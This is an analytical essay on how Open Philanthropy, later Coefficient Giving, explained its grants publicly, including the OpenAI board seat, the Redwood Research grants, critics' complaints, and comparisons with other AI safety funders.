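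None of the readers in the 2017 discussion took up this point, but Karnofsky's earlier statements bear on it. He had told Muehlhauser that he would want most of the writing even with no outside readers, and Open Philanthropy kept that benefit by continuing to write internally. In 2014 he had also said that discussing drafts with grantees often corrected GiveWell on key points and helped it understand the situation better. Open Philanthropy lost that benefit with internal documents, because grantees didn't see them.

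The pages did take extra effort because of how Open Philanthropy had chosen to divide the work. That is a reason to publish fewer or shorter pages under that division, but it doesn't show that the old arrangement was worse for readers.

### The big picture and the single grant

Karnofsky believed readers could mostly get what they needed without grant pages, which would make all of this matter less. The benefit he now valued most was helping people understand how Open Philanthropy thought and why it had made its major choices, so that they could decide whether its style of reasoning appealed to them and other philanthropists would have something to think about. He believed that sharing a lot of information about its thinking would achieve "essentially this full set of benefits" without explaining each grant. Its annual reviews, page of notable lessons and account of how it chose causes already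 achieved much of this.

Naik thought Karnofsky's recent big-picture posts were too vague to do this, including the post on openness, one on which beings deserve moral concern, and one on dividing money between different moral outlooks. Naik suspected that Karnofsky was trying to write things nobody could object to, and compared comment counts. Four vague posts had 1, 1, 6 and 8 comments, while four more specific ones had 7, 14, 17 and 27. Another reader replied that controversial or flawed posts attract comments while solid ones often don't, so the counts were a poor measure of value.

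Karnofsky denied that he was vague on purpose. Broad posts drew on many premises, some hard to put into words, and he had to trade precision against breadth and time. He wanted to help readers find where they disagreed with him, not to give them "everything needed to evaluate our decisions", which he didn't consider feasible.

That answer is more or less a concession that the big-picture posts aren't enough for someone who wants to check a particular grant. Suppose a donor in 2020 wondered whether MIRI should get $7.7 million. The posts could explain why Open Philanthropy worked on AI risk and why it was willing to fund projects that would probably fail, but not why it chose this group or this amount, or what it thought of MIRI's new research.

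Checks of this kind were central to Karnofsky's 2014 explanation of why readers trusted GiveWell. He doubted that any reader checked most of its claims. He thought readers trusted it because they could pick out any claim that looked wrong and follow the links and footnotes until they understood its basis. Some did this often, while others hardly did it at all and relied on people who had. He expected that GiveWell would find it much harder to be credible to any of these readers without extensive public documentation. His 2016 post did not mention these spot-checks.

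A spot-check works only if the reader chooses what to look at. Under the 2016 rule, the staff chose which grants to write about, and they favoured ones that were representative or interesting to discuss. Readers could learn a lot from those pages about how Open Philanthropy reasoned at its clearest, but very little about whether it had good reasons for its other grants. Karnofsky could fairly reply that Open Philanthropy needed this kind of trust less than GiveWell did, because it was not asking the public to follow its recommendations.

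Readers with a specific doubt about a grant could still ask about it. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky promised that he or a colleague would answer any direct question posted in a comment on Open Philanthropy's blog, even on an old post. He also felt he owed a response to people who asked by email or at events, though he said he tried not to say more than an answer required. In Naik's list of comments, the only comment on one of the recent posts was a question that nobody had answered yet.

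### The annual reviews of 2017 to 2019

The next three annual reviews add almost nothing to the argument. In the first, published in March 2017, Karnofsky listed the "revised approach to information sharing" among the year's improvements but didn't say how it was working. He thought careful communication mattered more now that Open Philanthropy was giving away much more money, and said it made many grants with little idea of the communications problems they might cause. He hoped outside firms or new staff would help, and might also make its public writing "more digestible".

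A year later, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had hired a communications officer and now reviewed all public content for possible communications problems before posting, which further increased the work of publishing a little. Staff had also completed internal "portfolio reviews" of the grants on AI and on farm animal welfare, covering their impact and the lessons learned, and Karnofsky said they might publish summaries. Readers could have learned from these how some of the grants had turned out. In April 2019, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he said that Open Philanthropy had not yet produced public summaries of its reviews on farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, but might still do so. He did not mention the AI review.

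None of the three reviews gives a new reason for writing less about grants or examines whether the reasons from 2016 had held up. But the 2019 review announced a new effort to be open about the big picture. Staff would examine debatable beliefs that shaped how Open Philanthropy divided its money between causes, such as a real chance of transformative AI by 2036. They would write up the arguments on both sides, partly so that outsiders could understand and criticise them. Karnofsky evidently still thought outsiders might have something useful to say, at least about the premises behind the grants.

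## Criticism of how the AI grants were explained

The February 2017 discussion was about openness in general. A month later, critics had a specific case to argue over when Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, an AI lab founded in 2015 that was then a nonprofit.

### The board seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its grant to OpenAI at some length, largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure. The grant gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend on any of its work. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

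Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived soon, a leading lab like OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk. Close involvement could lead to more safety work inside the lab, make such work more respectable elsewhere, and teach Open Philanthropy about the field. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied by proposing the partnership.

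Open Philanthropy expected the size of its $30 million grant to OpenAI to surprise readers. It thought that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult", so it offered a few notes instead. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It distrusted plans for ten or more years ahead, so it preferred being able to respond to many situations over backing any single line of research. OpenAI also had enough other funding that Open Philanthropy's share would not be too large. These notes explain why Open Philanthropy wanted a seat on OpenAI's board, but not why the seat should cost $30 million or whether $10 million would have been enough.

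In its older writeups on FLI and MIRI, Open Philanthropy discussed what might go wrong with the grants. In its OpenAI writeup, it mentioned that it had once disagreed with OpenAI about distributing AI widely, but it did not discuss whether its money or reputation might speed up the technology it was worried about.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that it had relied largely on its technical advisors in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs that best fitted its criteria, and that two of those advisors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI, the grantee. It also disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

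### Hoffman's objections

Many of the blogger Ben Hoffman's objections were to the OpenAI grant itself. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that a second leading lab made a race with DeepMind more likely, and that publishing its results would help less careful groups catch up. He also argued that if OpenAI's research turned out to have little to do with superintelligence, the lab would still draw money and talent away from people working on the real problem.

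In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), Hoffman responded to people who had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had pledged. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A better grant page could have shown whether Open Philanthropy had considered these objections, though it would not have answered them.

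Hoffman made a narrower complaint about the explanation in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He wrote that buying influence over a lab implies a claim to better judgement than that of the people running it, and he saw no track record to support that claim. He accepted that insiders might know things that were hard to communicate. The family tie worried him "in the absence of a clear compelling specific case", but would not have if the grant had obviously been a good idea.

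That criticism is a little harsh, because Open Philanthropy had made a fairly specific case for having influence at a leading lab. It had said much less about why Karnofsky in particular would use that influence well, and the personal ties mattered most on that question.

Hoffman also disputed the idea that Open Philanthropy didn't need the public's trust. The Centre for Effective Altruism had just launched EA Funds, which invited ordinary donors to let experts decide where their money went. Staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy managed all four funds, and Beckstead ran two of them. Hoffman thought outsiders should wait for results before giving these people more responsibility. Although the donors were not funding Open Philanthropy's own grants, they had a reason to want to know how its staff made decisions.

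In the comments under Hoffman's post on the price, readers offered their own explanations. One theory was that OpenAI would have given the seat away but charged for it so that it could refuse other organisations. Others were that the money was for a secret project, that it was a trial payment before larger ones, and that Open Philanthropy wanted to distance AI safety from MIRI's abrasive manner. The reader who had offered the first two theories later said that they were invented. Hoffman pointed out that most of the theories assumed somebody was misleading the public, and said he would consider only the reasons Open Philanthropy had given.

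### What came out later about the seat

Open Philanthropy planned to review its partnership with OpenAI informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years. The main questions were whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk and whether the partnership was helping it become one. Open Philanthropy did not promise to publish its findings. When a reader later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how Open Philanthropy had used its seat on OpenAI's board, no one who replied cited a review.

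The fullest reply came from someone on the funder's side who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. They were unsure what they could legally share, but said Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda. They thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably just have raised its next funding round sooner. They also remembered Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, offering the seat casually, more as an invitation than a sale. If so, it is even harder to see why the partnership needed $30 million. Another commenter remembered hearing Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy say the seat had led to good changes that she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement.

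Karnofsky discussed the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare, but he thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He still saw benefits in having taken part in its early decisions. None of these accounts identified a decision that OpenAI would have made differently without him. Board members are normally bound by confidentiality, so Open Philanthropy would always have had trouble reporting on the kind of influence it had bought.

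### Personal ties after August 2017

Five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it also removed most of the old ones from its website. It said that its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant.

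The OpenAI disclosure was one of those Open Philanthropy kept. Naik had posted about the grant on 31 March, and Hoffman had since written about the family tie, so removing the disclosure would have protected little privacy. But this exception is odd because it keeps only disclosures of ties that critics have already noticed.

Open Philanthropy continued to disclose some ties. In its 2023 call for proposals to test AI agents, it mentioned that Cotra, who was leading the call, was married to Christiano, the founder of the organisation where one of the call's example projects began. It also managed conflicts internally. By 2025, according to its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, grant investigators had to list their close relationships and update the list at least once a year. The legal team could then require an investigator to disclose a relationship to the people approving a grant,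 bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case.

A procedure like this may well protect decisions better than a public note does. Outsiders can read the rules, but for most grants they can't tell whether a conflict of interest came up or how Open Philanthropy handled it.

### Redwood Research and Grilo's count

Open Philanthropy published a long page about its OpenAI grant, which readers could dispute, but much less about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. In 2021 it recommended four grants to Redwood, worth $9.42 million in total, and described it as a new institution trying to understand and make progress on alignment.

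A year later Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.7 million to Redwood over 18 months and explained the grant in two sentences. One gave the amount, the period and the recipient, and the other described Redwood as a nonprofit focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests. A final line linked to the 2021 grants and to the AI focus area. In 2023 Open Philanthropy used the same description for a further $5.3 million.

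Open Philanthropy probably had little to report about Redwood's results in 2021, but by 2022 a donor might reasonably have asked what the first $9.42 million had paid for. The short MIRI pages of 2019 and 2020 could at least refer readers to earlier writeups, whereas Redwood's 2022 page linked to 2021 grants that were also published without reasoning.

Short write-ups like Redwood's were common among Open Philanthropy's large grants. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants*, counted the paragraphs on the page for the largest grant in each of 30 areas, leaving out standard notices. The grants averaged $14.2 million and the text averaged 2.5 paragraphs. Twenty-three of the 30 pages had a single paragraph, so the other seven averaged more than seven paragraphs.

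The sample covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes, from animal welfare to scientific research, so it doesn't show that AI grants got less explanation than others. Paragraphs are also a rough measure, especially since Grilo counted a whole bulleted list as one. But Toner had written in 2017 that larger grants were more likely to get a longer writeup, and the grants in the sample were the largest in their areas. If most of them got one paragraph, size can't have had much effect on the length of writeups by 2024.

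### The argument over longer pages

The most popular reply to Grilo came from a forum user, MathiasKB, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought they were pretty good. MathiasKB wanted all of them to be public, but predicted that if they were, somebody would find factual errors, somebody else would call the work irresponsible and demand a response, and a later post would cite the episode as proof of incompetent leadership. MathiasKB thought the errors would be real but not worth the effort of preventing. Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic of effective altruism's institutions, agreed about the danger. He had published his own rough evaluations when he worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four EA Funds.

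Others thought GiveWell's experience showed otherwise. It publishes detailed spreadsheets, critics challenge them, and it has dropped whole programmes after finding that its first estimates were too optimistic. People still respect it, and one reader said the spreadsheets made them take its judgement much more seriously.

Open Philanthropy had also been criticised when it published nothing. Its funding of Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford intended as a conference venue, had caused a heated argument before it wrote about the grant. The comparison with GiveWell is limited because GiveWell's readers want analysis, while some of Open Philanthropy's would be looking for a scandal. But as Grilo pointed out, criticism is also less dangerous to an organisation funded by a billionaire who largely agrees with its strategy.

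Much of the disagreement disappears if Open Philanthropy can publish something between one paragraph and the whole internal file. Jason, a commenter, argued that an error in a five-paragraph summary would probably matter more than an average error in a 30-page document, because the summary would contain only the main reasons. Such errors would be worth finding. Jason later suggested writing properly about a random 10% of grants, chosen only after the decisions were made. Grilo thought this would give more than half the value of writing about all of them. Random selection would also answer the objection that the 2016 rule lets staff choose which grants readers can examine.

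Linch Zhang of EA Funds defended short descriptions by citing the work that longer ones would take. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 200 grants a year, and Zhang was more or less the only person at EA Funds with the time and inclination to write about them publicly. Grilo had calculated that Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, published about 52 times as many words per dollar as EA Funds. Zhang replied that word counts were a poor measure of information and that it would be better to find out how much donors knew about each organisation. Grilo agreed that the measure was far from ideal, but said that the median description in the EA Funds database, at 15 words, was too short to judge anything by.

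Zhang's warning about word counts was right, and it also applies to Grilo's paragraphs. But the argument that detailed explanations take too much staff time is much stronger for EA Funds, with about two full-time employees, than for Open Philanthropy, with about 120. Nobody in the discussion wrote on Open Philanthropy's behalf, so readers didn't learn whether it still agreed with Karnofsky's reasons.

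### The grants for testing AI agents

A smaller dispute began a few months later, in July 2024, over two AI safety grants with short pages. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a forum user called defun suggested that money meant for safety was going to people who were making AI more capable. The grants funded benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI can do) for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a project under Karthik Narasimhan, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for one under Graham Neubig. Both professors also built agents, and Neubig had co-founded a company whose main product was an open-source agent for writing software.

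Open Philanthropy listed the amount, the purpose and the professor's name on the Princeton grant page, and mentioned that the grant came from a call for proposals. The call was long and addressed much of the concern. Open Philanthropy explained there that researchers disagreed widely about how soon agents could do consequential work, and that existing tests could not settle the matter. It excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents, though it expected that some projects might incidentally improve agents a little. It also accepted that good benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but judged the benefits greater.

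Before launching the call, Cotra asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether it was a good idea. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, and one leaned negative. Max Nadeau, who presented the call in a webinar, said he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

These were the grantmakers' closest thing to an answer, given months before anyone complained. defun knew about the webinar and linked to the survey, but still had doubts about these two grants. Another reader thought the Carnegie Mellon money was directly funding Neubig's open-source agent. The grant was for a benchmark, but a single sentence about its purpose did little to rule that out. One commenter was mildly sceptical of the grants, but said outsiders could not easily second-guess the decision without knowing what information the funders had.

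The general explanation was enough to show why anyone worried about AI should pay for such tests, but it could not show why Open Philanthropy chose these two professors, why one benchmark should cost a million dollars, or how anyone would keep the work separate from a company's product. A few more sentences on each page could have covered this.

### The end of the summaries

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organization produced a page with a brief summary for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025, when it stopped. Each of its funds now has a database that includes the vast majority of that fund's grants. Entries usually appear within a few months, and some cover several similar grants.

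Coefficient Giving gave no reason there for dropping the summaries. It may have wanted to avoid the work of producing them, though this is only a guess. By Open Philanthropy's account, the communications team drafted text on what each grant was for and why the organisation had made it, the grant investigator approved the text, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. A backlog sometimes delayed publication. That is a lot of work for a page like Redwood's, and if the organisation no longer meant to explain its grants, it might reasonably have decided to stop doing it.

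The old summaries are still available through a link from Coefficient Giving's site, and Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* repeats the text of one of them. Some of the summaries differ from the versions Open Philanthropy first published, because it had removed the relationship disclosures and, after a policy change in 2023, the names of some individual grantees.

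Readers lose very little when a database entry replaces the summary of a grant like Redwood's in 2022, because the summary contained hardly any reasoning. The greater loss is that grants no longer have a standard page where reasons could appear if needed. Coefficient Giving still publishes its general thinking. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the dangers that most concern the organization, including AI that helps people design biological weapons and humanity losing control of advanced systems. This is roughly what Karnofsky recommended in 2016, which was to explain the big picture publicly and say little about each grant.

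Recent critics have worried more about changes they couldn't see than about the length of grant pages. Ozzie Gooen learned only afterwards that the team comparing causes within global catastrophic risk had disappeared in mid-2025, and knew of no public announcement. Habryka gave his account of Open Philanthropy and its main donors in an interview that TimothyTelleenLawton published as *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. Open Philanthropy disputed his account in a written response.

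In other forum discussions, one critic claimed that groups which annoyed Open Philanthropy's allies or donors would never hear this directly and would get less money over time. According to another comment, when Open Philanthropy did not recommend a grant to Good Ventures, readers could once roughly assume that its staff thought other grants were better value, but they no longer could because the relationship between the two organisations had changed. Longer grant pages would not settle either point, because both are about money that a group did not receive.

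### What other funders publish

In 2016 Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to keep publishing far more than other funders. By the time of Grilo's count, its pages were about as long as those of several other AI safety funders.

| Funder | What it usually published about a grant in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | One paragraph, even for most of the largest grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | About the same, though probably not for every grant |
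| Future of Life Institute | About the same |
| Long-Term Future Fund | One sentence, with a few paragraphs on a small sample |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A few words |
| Manifund | The application itself and a few paragraphs of comments |

The Long-Term Future Fund once wrote detailed reasons for every grant, when it made 27 in a round. In a later report covering 327 grants, it wrote a few paragraphs each on only 15, picked at random from groups sorted by how good the grants seemed. This is close to Jason's proposal and shows that a small funder can manage it.

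Manifund, a funding platform, avoids most of the work of writing grant explanations by having people apply in public. Its founder, Austin Chen, estimated that a public application gives readers about 70% of what the grantmaker knows, and that at least 80% of applicants in effective altruism could publish theirs. Manifund had moved only about $3 million when he made these estimates, and applications contain the grantee's case for funding but not the funder's doubts. Open Philanthropy wrote its own descriptions, which saved grantees some work but left readers with almost no information when its staff had no time to write.
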